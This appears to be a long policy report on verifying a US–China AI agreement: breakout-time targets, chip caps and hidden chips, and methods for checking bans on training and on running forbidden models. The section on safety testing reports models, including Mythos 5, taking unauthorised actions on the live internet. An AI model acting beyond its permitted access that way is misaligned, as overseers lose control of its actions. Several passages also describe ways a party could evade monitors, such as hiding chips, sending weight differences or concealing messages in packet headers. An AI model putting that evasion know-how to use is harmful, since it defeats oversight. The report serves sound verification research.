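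Two to three years is longer than the one year that American negotiators wanted from Iran, because the proposal's author expects large errors in any AI estimate. He or she would rather aim for three years and get one than aim for one and get four months. A three-year target therefore allows for an estimate that is off by a factor of three, whereas the dispute over how well Iran's centrifuges worked changed the Iran estimate by a factor of only about 1.4.

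To reach the target, the author would freeze AI where it is and also destroy the weights of some existing models, including at least OpenAI's GPT-6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5.1. The author admits that this choice of models is a gut instinct. Negotiators could also trade models against chips. Keeping GPT-6 with a certain number of chips might give the same breakout time as keeping only an older model with twice as many. If a more efficient training method leaked, the body in charge would lower the permitted level and could order more weights destroyed. If someone published a model above the limit, each party could hold fewer chips.

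The best part of this approach is the trade between models and chips. It lets negotiators measure two very different concessions on one scale, as breakout time did for Iran's centrifuges and uranium. It also shows that a limit has to tighten over time to keep the same effect.

The two-to-three-year target is harder to defend on the proposal's own figures. Its author thinks that in September 2026 leading developers were one to two years from full recursive self-improvement, and that open models were six to eight months behind the leaders. If every private model were deleted, developers could still start from the open ones. At the leaders' pace, they would then need between a year and a half and two years and eight months to reach full recursive self-improvement. Deletion alone therefore misses the two-year minimum over much of that range and never reaches three years. Cutting chips would have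 to provide the rest of the delay.

The necessary cuts are easier to calculate for a model that already exists. Suppose a model took 10²⁷ FLOP to train. If its owner deleted the weights but kept a million H100-equivalents, it could retrain the model in 29 days. To extend this to two years, negotiators would have to limit the owner to about 40,000 chips. If training efficiency kept tripling each year and the owner started at the best moment, the limit would have to be about 26,000. Norvane has twice that many. A government would be asking its largest companies to give up nearly all their computing power, including what they use to serve customers, and this would only delay a *return* to a known model.

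Small caps also make hidden chips matter more. Epoch AI estimated with 90% confidence that smugglers took between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. Even the low figure is eleven times a cap of 26,000. The smugglers were evading American export officials, which is easier than hiding chips from inspectors inside China would be, and the chips probably went to many buyers. But a party that could hide even a small fraction of such a stock would have more hidden chips than the cap allowed it to have openly.

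Deletion could slow followers more than it slows the company that made the model. The House committee found that much of the apparent progress of Chinese developers rests on capabilities they extracted from American models through distillation. If the strongest American models were deleted, these developers would have less to extract. Switching the models off would have the same effect while they stayed off, but deletion also protects against someone switching them on again.

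A bigger difficulty is that no one knows how many FLOP, or which discoveries, separate GPT-6 from fully autonomous self-improvement. Estimates of Iran's breakout time, by contrast, measured how long it would take to produce a known quantity of weapons-grade uranium. Any statement that a model is "two years away" from self-improvement therefore depends on a forecast, and two governments with different forecasts could disagree about whether the agreement allows that model.

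Uranium enrichment speeds up near the end too, because the last steps take the least work, although the proposal describes such acceleration as something that sets AI apart. Physicists can calculate exactly how enrichment speeds up, and the curve stays the same from year to year, while the shape of the curve for AI is in dispute. This uncertainty strengthens the case for a wide safety margin. It also means that the authority would have to revise its estimates often and act on them quickly, perhaps by ordering companies to destroy models worth billions of dollars. By comparison, governments took six years just to bring back sanctions on Iran.

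### Hidden chips and the ten-year estimate

Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, estimate that a cheater with few chips would need much longer. Scott Alexander, who contributed to the group's work, summarises the estimate in *Introducing Plan A* (2026), on its proposal for joint American and Chinese control of AI chips. The forecasters think the two governments could find 98.5% of existing chips. If China hid the other 1.5% of its computing and used it to build the most dangerous military AI it could, they calculate that China would need "somewhere north of a decade" to set off rapid AI self-improvement and gain a decisive advantage.

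Finding that many chips is plausible mainly because few are in small or obscure places. Alexander notes that most are in giant data centres that each use as much electricity as a power plant produces, and that inspectors could trace the rest through sales records from Nvidia and the factories that make its chips. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview with Kokotajlo, say about 99% of chips are in large data centres that a government could declare.

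One reader asked the forecasters why a secret project would need ten years to do what the leading companies, in the same scenario, were about to do in one. They answered that the project would have far fewer chips. In the scenario, it has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, while the world has about 200 million at the start of 2029, about half of them used for AI research. If progress were proportional to the number of chips, the secret project would need 200 years to match one year of everyone else's research. By comparison, about ten years is a cautious estimate. It allows for diminishing returns on extra chips and for new methods reaching the project through leaks or through the research that the plan would make companies publish.

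The same 500,000 chips could repeat a 10²⁷ FLOP training run in 58 days. A secret project that would take a decade to overtake the rest of the world could therefore rebuild a 2026 model in about two months, if it had the method. The ten-year figure offers some reassurance about superintelligence, but it is almost irrelevant to an agreement that orders parties to delete models they already have.

The speed of return also depends heavily on how many chips a government can hide. The forecasters have said that China, with a year to prepare and against a competent American search, could probably divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing without leaving unambiguous evidence. Alexander's figure is a share of China's own chips. If China had a fifth of the world total, 1.4% of the world's chips would be 7% of its own, nearly five times Alexander's figure. Epoch's median estimate is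 that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled by the end of 2025, roughly a third of all China's computing. Sales records would have placed many of those chips in other countries, which is a good reason not to rely on paperwork, though inspectors could still find the chips by looking for the buildings and the power supply.

Some critics think the forecasters overestimate the importance of chips. If a researcher found a way for AI to learn more like the human brain, which runs on very little power, a secret project might need only a small fraction of today's computing. The forecasters reply that people have tried to copy the brain for a long time without success, and that large advances that work on small clusters have been rare. That is a fair reading of the past, but the past may not be a good guide, because the plan would run for more than ten years and researchers would have help from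 far more capable AI than they have ever had.

The estimate rests on an uncertain model of AI progress. The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) forecast fully automated coding three to five years later than the group's previous model did, in large part because it expected AI to speed up research less before that point. If one revised assumption can move a forecast that far, "north of a decade" should probably have an error range of several years on either side. METR's findings at Anthropic suggest a shorter time, because a secret project could start with models that are already good at research. The forecasters say that secret projects become much more worrying if an agreement starts after AI has begun to automate that work.

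Both estimates of how far a team is from danger can be roughly right, because the September proposal describes a team with ample resources and the AI Futures Project describes one with a tiny share of the world's chips. Together, they suggest that taking away chips delays a *new* capability much more than deleting weights does.

The AI Futures forecasters think an agreement is more likely to collapse openly than to be defeated by a secret project. They estimate around a 10% chance that a secret project would build AI better than top human experts before 2040 without being detected, and about a 50% chance that the agreement would dissolve or badly weaken by then. A party that leaves openly has no need to hide its chips, so it could use all of them from the first day, along with any model weights it had kept.

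## Can a ban on training be verified?

Inspectors could probably check a ban on the largest training runs with methods that mostly exist, as long as governments let them into data centres. A stricter ban, or one that inspectors had to check with little access, would need technology that is still years away. Checks on training would not reveal a model finished before the monitoring began.

### Why training is the easiest activity to watch

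A large training run takes thousands of specialised chips running for weeks. The ten-week run in the earlier example, on 50,000 H100s, would draw about 50 megawatts, roughly as much as 40,000 American homes. Unlike weights or engineers' knowledge, chips are scarce and hard to hide in bulk, so nearly every verification proposal starts with them.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide verification into four questions. Inspectors need to know whether the owner used its declared chips as it reported, whether that use followed the rules, whether the declared chips were also used for anything the owner left out, and whether anyone has undeclared chips. A cheater would look for the question that inspectors answer worst, so an agreement is only about as strong as that answer. For Syria's chemical weapons, the weak point was whether the declaration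 was complete.

### Finding the chips

The simplest method is an inventory. Each government lists the data centres that hold AI chips, and inspectors visit, count the chips, check identifiers on a random sample and install cameras to detect whether any are removed. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), estimates that governments could have this working in under a year. An inventory would show where the declared chips are, but not what they are used for.

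New chips are fairly easy to follow because so few companies can make them. Taiwan's TSMC manufactures almost all of the most advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print their finest features. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight verification proposals and concluded that inspectors could track every new chip from the factory to a monitored building. Governments could halt production if tracking failed.

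Chips that companies have already sold are harder to account for. Koopmanschap and Barten start from Epoch AI's public data, which cover 20.2 million AI chips and link 15.7 million of them, or 78%, to a company. They expect further work to trace most of the rest and leave roughly a million unaccounted for. That would be about 5% of the total, compared with the 1.5% that the AI Futures Project expects two determined governments to miss. The lower figure is possible because governments can demand sales records and search buildings, which Epoch can't, but nobody has yet tried to achieve it.

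Inspectors could also look for the data centres. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents uses about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks unusually large for the building. In one test, a program that searched satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones. Smaller sites can have the same kind of cooling as a hospital or a supermarket. Four misses is a tiny sample, and intelligence agencies may do better than a program working from public images, but the test involved no deliberate concealment. Koopmanschap and Barten would not rule out that a deliberately hidden site could hold between 10,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents.

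How much a hidden site matters depends on where the agreement sets its limit. By the formula in the previous section, 10,000 H100-equivalents need almost eight years for a run of 10²⁷ FLOP but only three days for one of 10²⁴. Four of the eight proposals set a firm limit on training: one at 10²⁴, one at 10²⁵ and two at 10²⁷. A single site too small for satellites to pick out is hardly a threat under the loosest limit, but it could break an agreement with the strictest limit within days. If training methods keep getting three times more efficient every year, a capability that takes 10²⁷ FLOP now will take 10²⁴ in a little over six years. Preventing that capability will then require a stricter limit and a search for much smaller sites.

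Scher and Thiergart therefore recommend tracking the chips rather than relying on a search for secret data centres. Chips could eventually help show where they are by replying to messages from servers at known places, since the delay limits how far away a chip can be. A reply within 10 milliseconds would put the chip at most 1,500 kilometres from the server, because no signal travels faster than light. The chip would sign each reply with a secret key, so the method works only if nobody can extract the key. Scher and Thiergart doubt that current chips are secure enough to stop a capable government, and estimate that the method would take two to four years.

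### Inspections on demand

An inventory covers only the buildings listed on it, so six of the eight proposals include challenge inspections, in which one party can demand to visit a site it suspects.

The Chemical Weapons Convention has strong rules for challenge inspections. Its Executive Council can block a request only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours, and the accused state must give inspectors access within 108 hours of their arrival in the country. Yet no member requested one in the first 25 years, even when several openly accused Syria of lying. A request amounts to a public accusation. The accuser may have to reveal how it got its information, and it will look foolish if inspectors find nothing.

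Arms control treaties have also used inspection quotas. Under New START, each side could make up to 18 short-notice inspections a year at the other's declared bases without accusing anyone. A quota of visits to suspected AI sites would make a request less insulting, although the parties would have to agree on a number. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to check a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Seismographs couldn't always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors were needed. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, an article on AI verification, points out that each number was a government's judgement of how much doubt it could accept, and that neither came from a scientist. The treaty the two countries signed later that year did not cover underground tests.

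With a delay of 108 hours, a challenge inspection is much better at finding a secret data centre than at finding what somebody trained there. Ten thousand H100s fill about 1,250 servers, which together weigh around 160 tonnes. An owner who moved them in that time would leave behind the power lines and cooling equipment, and satellites might see the lorries. But the same owner could copy a finished model in under half an hour.

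### Limits on the links between chips

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to find out whether the chips are training a large model. One method is to make large-scale training impractical on a given set of machines, so inspectors do not have to identify every job.

Chips that train a model together exchange far more data than chips that answer users' questions. Training chips must keep combining the corrections each has computed for the model's weights, while the others mostly send short pieces of text. Scher and Thiergart calculated the difference for Llama 3.1, a Meta model with 405 billion weights. A full set of corrections is 812 gigabytes, and a conventional training run exchanges one about every 6.2 seconds, or 131 gigabytes per second. They estimated that a group of chips serving users would need only about 85 kilobytes per second, roughly 1.5 million times less.

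A data centre could therefore divide its chips into "pods" of, for example, 128, with fast connections inside each pod and very slow ones to everything else. Inspectors would check the cables and switches and install cameras, without seeing any code. Scher and Thiergart assumed that better training methods could cut the necessary traffic by a factor of 10,000, to about 13 megabytes per second. They suggested a cap of 125 kilobytes per second, far below ordinary home broadband, so that training would be a hundred times slower even with those methods. At that speed, loading Llama into a pod would take 75 days, so the operator would also need a fast connection perhaps once every two days. Pods that produce images or video might need looser limits and closer supervision.

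This method is attractive because it doesn't depend on anything the owner says. If the limits hold, a pod can't usefully take part in a larger run, but it can still train a model by itself. At 40% of their rated speed, 128 H100s would need about 62 years for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, but only seven and a half months for 10²⁴. Link limits therefore suit a ban on very large runs much better than the 10²⁴ limit in MIRI's own draft agreement, which would need smaller pods or additional checks. They would also be less effective if training came to consist mainly of generating text for the model to learn from, since that is inference and needs little communication. Scher and Thiergart give the method less than a year in one part of their report and less than two in another.

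A chip that could run models but not train them would make much of this unnecessary. MIRI's *Summary* of the report, from March 2026, describes a growing market for chips specialised for inference. The chips on sale would probably be inefficient for large-scale training, but they weren't designed to prevent it, so a determined government might be able to train models on them anyway.

### Recognising and re-running the work

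Inspectors could also meter the chips and try to recognise training by its power use and network traffic. Researchers have sorted computing jobs this way with some success, but nobody in those studies was trying to disguise the jobs. Scher and Thiergart expect that a government could disguise training and would willingly accept the burden of doing so.

One proposal would give inspectors a better basis for comparison. The operator runs its usual permitted work while inspectors look at the code and record the meter readings. The inspectors then give up their access to the code and watch only the meters. If the readings later drift from the approved pattern, they can ask to see the code again. Scher and Thiergart think this could be ready in under two years. Baker and colleagues treat classification in general as a supplement because they consider it too coarse to settle any of their four questions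 alone.

Re-running gives much firmer evidence about what an owner has declared. It works like this:

1. The operator keeps a log of each training run, with the code, the data, the settings and regular checkpoints of the weights.
2. Inspectors pick short stretches of the run at random.
3. They load the checkpoint from the start of a stretch into a separate computer and repeat the training steps.
4. They compare their result with the operator's next checkpoint. If the two match closely enough, that stretch probably happened as the operator described.

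A match is good evidence but not proof. Researchers have found that an operator might be able to fake some records, and inspectors would need extra tests to catch this. Even if the records are genuine, the operator may have left out another run. To check for that, inspectors have to compare all the work they have confirmed with all the work the chips could have done, which the reports call compute accounting.

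Norvane's 50,000 chips provide 84 million chip-hours in ten weeks. Suppose inspectors can account for 95% of them. At the usual 40% of rated speed, the other 4.2 million chip-hours are enough for about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. This is a twentieth of what Norvane's forbidden model took, so the inspectors could be confident that the company had not retrained it from scratch. But it is six times what an agreement with a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would allow. Whether a 5% gap is acceptable therefore depends on the agreement, and inspectors may find it hard to get the gap that small. For example, chips often repeat calculations to save memory, so an honest operator's machines can do 50% more arithmetic than the training strictly required.

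Re-running also requires a computer that both sides trust with the owner's most valuable secrets. The inspectors would control the machines, and the owner would control what information left the building, which would be only a short answer such as "pass" or "fail". Each government would worry that the other had tampered with the hardware in the supply chain. Scher and Thiergart allow one to five years for the method. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) addresses part of this problem by proposing to record a fingerprint of all data entering and leaving a group of machines, which inspectors could later compare with the owner's declarations. The proposal covers only chips that inspectors already know about.

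Security features inside the chips could keep the same records automatically, but such features have a history of vulnerabilities. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 found in 2024 in the security features of Intel and AMD processors. Replacing four million insecure AI chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Inspectors could instead attach separate monitoring devices to existing chips, but this might require manufacturing and installing millions of them.

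### Whistleblowers and intelligence

A secret training project needs people as well as machines. OpenAI credited 287 people with work on GPT-4, and Google credited 1,254 with work on its Gemini models. Neither list is likely to include everyone who built or maintained the data centres.

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, each of which could in principle answer all four of their questions. The three technical layers are security features in chips, devices that tap the traffic between chips, and sensors that measure things like power. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They think these human methods could start soonest, because none of them requires new hardware. In a formal whistleblower programme, employees would regularly meet inspectors in person and would see some of their employer's declarations, so they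 could recognise false ones. Rewards might encourage them to come forward.

Nobody knows how well relying on human sources would work against a government that chose its staff carefully and watched them. In Syria, many of the people who knew about the hidden weapons talked to inspectors only after the government fell. AI may also reduce the number of engineers a project needs, and so the number of potential whistleblowers. Even so, human sources are valuable because they can expose both forbidden training and attempts to defeat the technical checks.

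### How long the methods would take

| Method | What it can establish | Time needed, according to Scher and Thiergart |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registry and counting visits | Where the declared chips are | Under 1 year |
| Limits on links between pods | That a pod is not part of a larger run | Under 1 or under 2 years |
| Meter readings compared with approved work | That chips are probably doing a known, permitted job | Under 2 years |
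| Chips that report their location | Roughly where a chip is, without a visit | 2–4 years |
| Re-running samples | That a declared run happened as described | 1–5 years |
| Secure monitors attached to chips | Compliance with many different rules | 2–5 years |

These estimates assume political will on the scale of the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. Scher and Thiergart call their assumptions "very optimistic" and have low confidence in most of the numbers. The waiting time depends on governments making a serious start, so it has not shrunk by two years since they published the estimates in November 2024. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found that the available methods were still of limited use for a treaty and that most of the suitable ones needed further research.

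In *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford report, Harack, Trager and colleagues judge that governments could not verify rules on data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort. Scher and Thiergart sound more hopeful, and think verification is probably feasible even if governments need it very soon. Most of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about how much inspectors may see. Scher and Thiergart rely on physical access where technology is missing, because an inspector who can read the code doesn't need a special device to find out what it does. The Oxford team assumes that armies and intelligence agencies will be using the same chips and won't let anyone read their code. It also assumes that developers can spread a training run over many small sites with little loss, and that training methods may improve rapidly.

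Baker and colleagues give no date. They cover only activities that use thousands of chips for several months, partly to avoid intruding on ordinary computing. Two thousand H100s working for two months would do about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so a ban at 10²⁴ FLOP falls below the scale their methods are meant to handle. The three reports are also not fully independent, because Scher co-wrote the Oxford report and Miles Brundage worked on both that report and Baker's.

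If governments needed a ban within a year, they would have to rely on cameras, on-site counts, link limits and interviews. These could be enough to stop runs of 10²⁶ FLOP or more at known sites, but they would also require letting foreign inspectors into the most valuable data centres in the United States and China.

### What training checks miss

A monitoring system that starts on 1 January has no record of the model that Norvane finished in November. An agreement could require companies to declare past training runs, as the Chemical Weapons Convention requires states to declare past transfers. Inspectors could re-run samples of the training if the company had kept its checkpoints, but otherwise they would have little to check the declaration against. Even a complete history would only show that the model once existed. Scher and Thiergart accept that governing AI becomes much harder once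 the danger comes from running existing models, because detecting that use requires other checks.

Further training of a finished model takes so little compute that it needs its own limit. MIRI's draft agreement sets one at 10²³ FLOP, a tenth of its limit for new models. A pod of 128 H100s could do that much training in just over three weeks. Of the four proposals with firm limits on training, only MIRI's gives a number for further training, though one of the others would require a licence for changes that make a model more capable. Licensing makes sense in principle, but enforcing it would require detecting unlicensed changes.

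Distillation, which trains a new model on a stronger model's answers, is a problem for any limit that counts FLOP, because the new run's count leaves out the far larger amount of compute used to train the stronger model. Producing the answers is inference, and the training that follows may be well below the limit. Re-running the training could help, because the operator's log includes the training data, and an agreement could ban data from forbidden models. Inspectors would then need a way to tell where a piece of text came from.

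A model can also become more capable without training. Many current models do better on hard problems when they write out a longer chain of reasoning before answering. If the owner allows ten times as much reasoning, the system can do things it couldn't do before, even though its weights haven't changed and an inspector would correctly report that no training took place. Daley therefore regards the amount of computing used in training as a practical warning sign for now, and expects that governments will have to change what they monitor as the technology develops.

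### When better monitoring makes agreement harder

Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, argued in an August 2026 publication that even a modest agreement between the United States and China could get caught in a loop. Under this agreement, the two countries would declare and monitor every training run above a certain size, without banning any.

To confirm the size of a training run, a monitor needs to know how many chips took part, how they were connected and how heavily they were used. The same data could reveal how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do military work. A government that fears this will restrict what it hands over, which leaves doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents of the agreement in the other country can cite that doubt to demand more access, which makes the first government more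 afraid of spying. AI makes this cycle worse because it can extract more from the same data. A government also has to consider what future systems might learn from records its rival stores today.

The argument is persuasive about the incentives, but it rests on analogies with older weapons that don't all support the same conclusion. Harack and colleagues note that new ways of verifying missiles made more agreements possible late in the Cold War, including the 1987 treaty that eliminated intermediate-range missiles. But missiles were easier than AI to tell apart from everything around them. Daley places AI between missile silos and biotechnology, where the same fermenter can make beer, vaccines or weapons. He also admits that his scheme works only if both countries want early warning. A country that expected a short lead in AI to become permanent would have no reason to take part, however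 good the monitoring was.

Daley doesn't think anyone can break the loop completely, but he suggests several ways to slow it. The most important is what he calls filterability, which means that monitors should be able to separate the evidence of compliance from everything else, and the inspected country should be able to check what they collected, kept and passed on. Link limits do fairly well by this standard, because inspectors learn how many chips a site has and how it connects them, but never see the code or the weights. Re-running does even better in theory, since only a "pass" or "fail" leaves the building, but it depends on the trusted computer that nobody yet knows how to provide. Comparing meter readings does worse, because inspectors must see the code at least briefly. Scher and Thiergart suggest that these inspectors could live on site with little contact with home until their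 knowledge is out of date, which might take months or a couple of years. That protects the code but not the meter readings, which a rival could still analyse years later. Whistleblowers and spies don't meet the standard at all, because no agreement can filter what they pass on.

Daley also wants experts to test the doubts about verification. Independent teams would try out ways of cheating under agreed conditions, then publish how likely each was to succeed while keeping the details secret. These tests would be useful for other proposals too. The figure of 10,000 H100-equivalents for satellite detection comes from one small test, and Scher and Thiergart describe their timetable as a set of quick estimates. With so little evidence, a politician can call almost any agreement either safe or impossible to verify. Baker and colleagues ask for similar tests and pilot programmes.

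Daley proposes that the two countries start joint trials before their negotiating positions harden. He follows the example of the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades developing methods that became part of the 1996 nuclear test ban treaty. AI is advancing too quickly for a process that long. If training methods became three times more efficient every year, the FLOP needed for a given capability would fall by a factor of about 240 over the five years that the Oxford report describes as necessary. Daley suggests short rounds of testing, perhaps unofficial at first, which the parties could revise as they went along.

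His last requirement is speed. If monitors detect a run only after its owner has trained and copied the model, he writes, they have provided "information, not a warning." He therefore wants chips or operators to supply evidence during training, a fast procedure for challenging suspicious activity, and penalties that start small, such as extra inspections, and grow. The time left in the run has to be longer than the time needed to detect it and respond, which is the same condition that the negotiators with Iran faced.

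If inspectors re-ran samples every week and took another week to check them, they could catch Norvane's ten-week run within two weeks, leaving about eight weeks for a response. If they audited the logs only once a quarter, they might find only a finished model. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP on 10,000 chips takes three days, less than the 108 hours that the Chemical Weapons Convention allows before inspectors get in. Monitoring can't give useful warning of a run that short, so an agreement would have to rely on measures that make it impossible, such as link limits or chips that won't work without a licence. Even when inspectors stop a long run in time, its owner still has the last checkpoint, which is as easy to copy as any other file.

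## Can a ban on using a trained model be verified?

Inspectors could probably tell if a company were running thousands of copies of a forbidden model in data centres they already monitor. They have no reliable way to detect a single copy running for one night, because it needs so few chips. How well anyone can verify a non-deployment promise therefore depends mostly on how much the model must be used to do harm. It also depends on what the promise covers, since a company can use a model in several ways without selling it.

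### What counts as use

Public release is the easiest use to detect, because a company that sells access to a model has to tell people about it, and any customer can check whether the model answers.

Access for selected partners is less visible, but people outside the developer still know about it. Employees at each of Anthropic's first partners for Mythos Preview, for example, worked with the model. Contracts could keep such an arrangement quiet for a while, but inspectors could interview the partners, who would have less reason than the developer to lie.

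A company can deploy a model internally without involving outsiders. Anthropic's staff were using Mythos Preview before the company announced it, and outsiders could not have known this from its products.

Safety testing is harder to classify. If an agreement banned it, owners couldn't find out how dangerous their models are or prepare defences against similar ones, so most negotiators would want an exemption. But a test runs the whole model, sometimes with its protections switched off, as in several incidents described in Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). In one, an outside evaluator's misconfigured test environment gave the model internet access. Separately, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test that deliberately gave it access. Anthropic paused some of its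 work after its own incidents and later resumed most of it under new safeguards.

A testing exemption would therefore need rules on isolation, and probably on the use of results. If a model finds real software flaws during a test, its owner learns of them even if the test is classed as research.

Training another model on a forbidden model's answers also involves use, because the forbidden model must run to produce them. But a ban on running the model would not cover answers its owner saved before an agreement took effect.

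The safest definition of use would probably cover any inference with the forbidden weights, regardless of who reads the output, and then list exceptions. Norvane's night in March would count as use. Compliance with such a broad ban would also be very hard to verify.

### One copy or thousands

Scher and colleagues argue that governments have to set limits before anyone trains a dangerous model. Once a model exists that could cause a catastrophe just by running, an agreement has to control inference as well as training, and they expect controls on inference to be more invasive. They apply the same argument to a model that could automate much of AI research, because it could make up for a shortage of chips by finding more efficient training methods.

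Sixteen H100s could hold Norvane's forbidden model, which has a trillion weights. If engineers store each weight in one byte instead of two, which usually reduces quality only slightly, the file takes up one terabyte. The chips have 80 gigabytes of memory each, or 1.28 terabytes together, which leaves 280 gigabytes for the text the model is working on. Scher and colleagues would let anyone keep up to sixteen H100-equivalents outside monitored sites. Those chips would need about five years for a training run at the proposed limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, but they could start running Norvane's finished model within a day.

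One loaded copy can also work on many tasks at once. Sixteen H100s running at 40% of their rated speed could produce up to 3,200 tokens a second if each token takes about 2 × 10¹² FLOP. Real systems often manage much less, because the chips sit idle while data arrives from memory. Even a quarter of that speed would produce about 29 million tokens in a ten-hour night, as much text as 200 long novels.

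Large-scale use is another matter. The table assumes 16 H100s per copy and about a kilowatt of power per chip, including cooling.

| Copies running | H100s needed | Power | Compared with Norvane's 50,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 16 kW | 0.03% |
| 100 | 1,600 | 1.6 MW | 3.2% |
| 625 | 10,000 | 10 MW | 20% |
| 100,000 | 1.6 million | 1.6 GW | 32 times as many |

A single copy draws about as much power as a dozen American homes. A hundred thousand copies would need most of the AI chips China had at the end of 2025. A 10-megawatt site could run 625 copies, and the satellite test in the previous section missed every data centre smaller than 10 megawatts.

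The number that matters depends on the harm. One copy might be enough to find a way into a particular company's network, or to help someone make a biological weapon over several weeks. Replacing a laboratory's research staff would take many more copies, as well as chips for the experiments. But AI research can benefit from very little use, since a single good idea from one night could be worth the risk.

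Scher and colleagues are therefore right about harms that need only one copy of a model, and their allowance of 16 chips would become a loophole if a model capable of such harm already existed. Their argument is weaker for harms that need thousands of copies, because tracking chips to prevent large training runs would already reveal where most of the necessary hardware is. Baker and colleagues accept this division in practice, since they only try to oversee mass deployment.

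### From a list of approved models to a verdict

At a monitored data centre, inspectors could check what the chips are running by combining several methods that researchers have mostly studied separately:

1. The owner registers a cryptographic fingerprint of every approved model.
2. Equipment at the edge of the data centre records fingerprints of all the data that enters and leaves.
3. Inspectors pick records at random, and the owner has to produce the original questions and answers.
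4. A sealed computer loads the approved model, checks its fingerprint against the register, runs the same questions again and reports whether the answers match.
5. Inspectors add up the chip time that the confirmed work needed and compare it with what the chips could have done.

A cryptographic fingerprint, or hash, is a short number that a computer calculates from a file. If anyone changes a single bit of the file, the number changes completely, and nobody can reconstruct the file from the number. Inspectors can therefore confirm that a data centre has loaded the approved weights without seeing them.

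The register has to list permitted models, because Norvane could evade a list of forbidden ones by changing a single weight slightly, which would give the file a new fingerprint. But companies also often change their permitted models, by training them a little further or compressing them. Each new version would need its own entry, and someone would have to decide whether it was still within the limit.

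A register would work better combined with the link limits from the previous section. Those limits alone do little to prevent use, because a pod of 128 chips is too small for a large training run but can hold eight copies of Norvane's model. However, the operator would need a temporary fast connection to load the model, and inspectors could supervise that connection and check the fingerprint of each file. Norvane might still evade these checks by sending only the differences between a permitted model and a forbidden version of it. Engineers can often store these differences in a gigabyte or less, which would take a little over two hours to send even at the capped speed of 125 kilobytes per second.

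### Recording what enters and leaves

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* gives the most detailed design for recording a data centre's traffic. Taps would sit on every cable between the chips and the outside world. At key points, a passive glass splitter would divide the light in an optical fibre so that the owner could watch everything sent to the inspectors. The inspectors would receive only fingerprints, and the owner would calculate the same fingerprints to check that nothing else was leaving with them. Neither side would have to trust a processor supplied by the other.

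The device would also rewrite unused parts of the traffic, such as spare fields in network packet headers, and change the timing of packets, because an owner could use either to hide messages. The paper estimates that a demonstration device would cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. Equipping a site that has 100,000 chips would cost more, and the owner would have to store all the recorded data for as long as inspectors might ask for it.

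Inspectors would need to check surprisingly few records. If a share p of the records is false and they check k at random, the chance that they find at least one is:

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With 3,200 checks, inspectors would have a 96% chance of catching an owner who misreported 0.1% of records, regardless of the amount of traffic. Suppose Norvane answered customers with one copy of its forbidden model, and that copy produced 0.032% of the company's answers, in line with its share of the chips. Inspectors would have a 64% chance of finding at least one of those answers with 3,200 checks and a 95% chance with about 9,400.

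Random checks are much worse at catching a rare event. If the model worked all night and Norvane sent out the result as one answer among 100 million, 9,400 checks would have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of including it. Taps at the edge of a data centre make it harder to get results out, but, as the paper acknowledges, they don't directly stop secret work inside. An engineer at the site could still read the answer on a screen, or Norvane could use it in another job on the same chips. Taps on the cables between the chips might help, and the authors are working on a design.

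### Re-running answers

To generate a token, a model scores every possible next token. The software then adds random noise to the scores and picks the token with the highest total. It produces this noise from a starting number called a seed, so anyone with the seed can reproduce the noise. An inspector with the same model, question and seed should therefore get the same answer.

In practice the answers differ slightly. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits, and the order depends on things like how busy the machine is. If two tokens have nearly equal scores, a tiny difference can change which one the model outputs. Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab gave a large model the same question 1,000 times with the random noise switched off and got 80 different answers.

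*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that allows for this. The inspectors' computer reads the owner's finished answer and calculates which token the approved model would have picked at each position with that seed. In tests, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly, and where they differed there were usually only two or three plausible alternatives. The method then adds up how far each mismatched token scored below the expected one, so a token the approved model would hardly ever have chosen counts much more than a near tie.

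The researchers tested whether this could reveal that a provider had secretly compressed a model by storing each weight in four bits. After 300 tokens, about a paragraph or two, the test separated compressed from honest versions almost perfectly, scoring above 0.999 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Swapping in a different, more capable model would usually change the choices much more than compressing the approved model does, so the test should catch it easily. Smaller changes were harder to detect. When the provider and the inspector used different types of chip, the test had difficulty detecting a slight increase in randomness with one of the models.

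Using the seed also prevents one way to cheat. Some earlier methods compare samples of the calculations inside the model. Norvane could defeat those methods by having its forbidden model write an answer, then running the approved model over the finished text and submitting the approved model's calculations. With a fixed seed, the answer has to be the one the approved model would have written. Inspectors would also need records of the questions, because Norvane could otherwise paste the forbidden model's answer into a question and ask the approved model to repeat it.

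These checks take little computing power. The owner does no extra computing, and the inspectors' computer can process a finished answer three to five times faster than the owner's chips could generate it, because it handles all the tokens at once. To re-run 1% of the answers from Norvane's 50,000 chips, inspectors would need about 100 to 170 chips.

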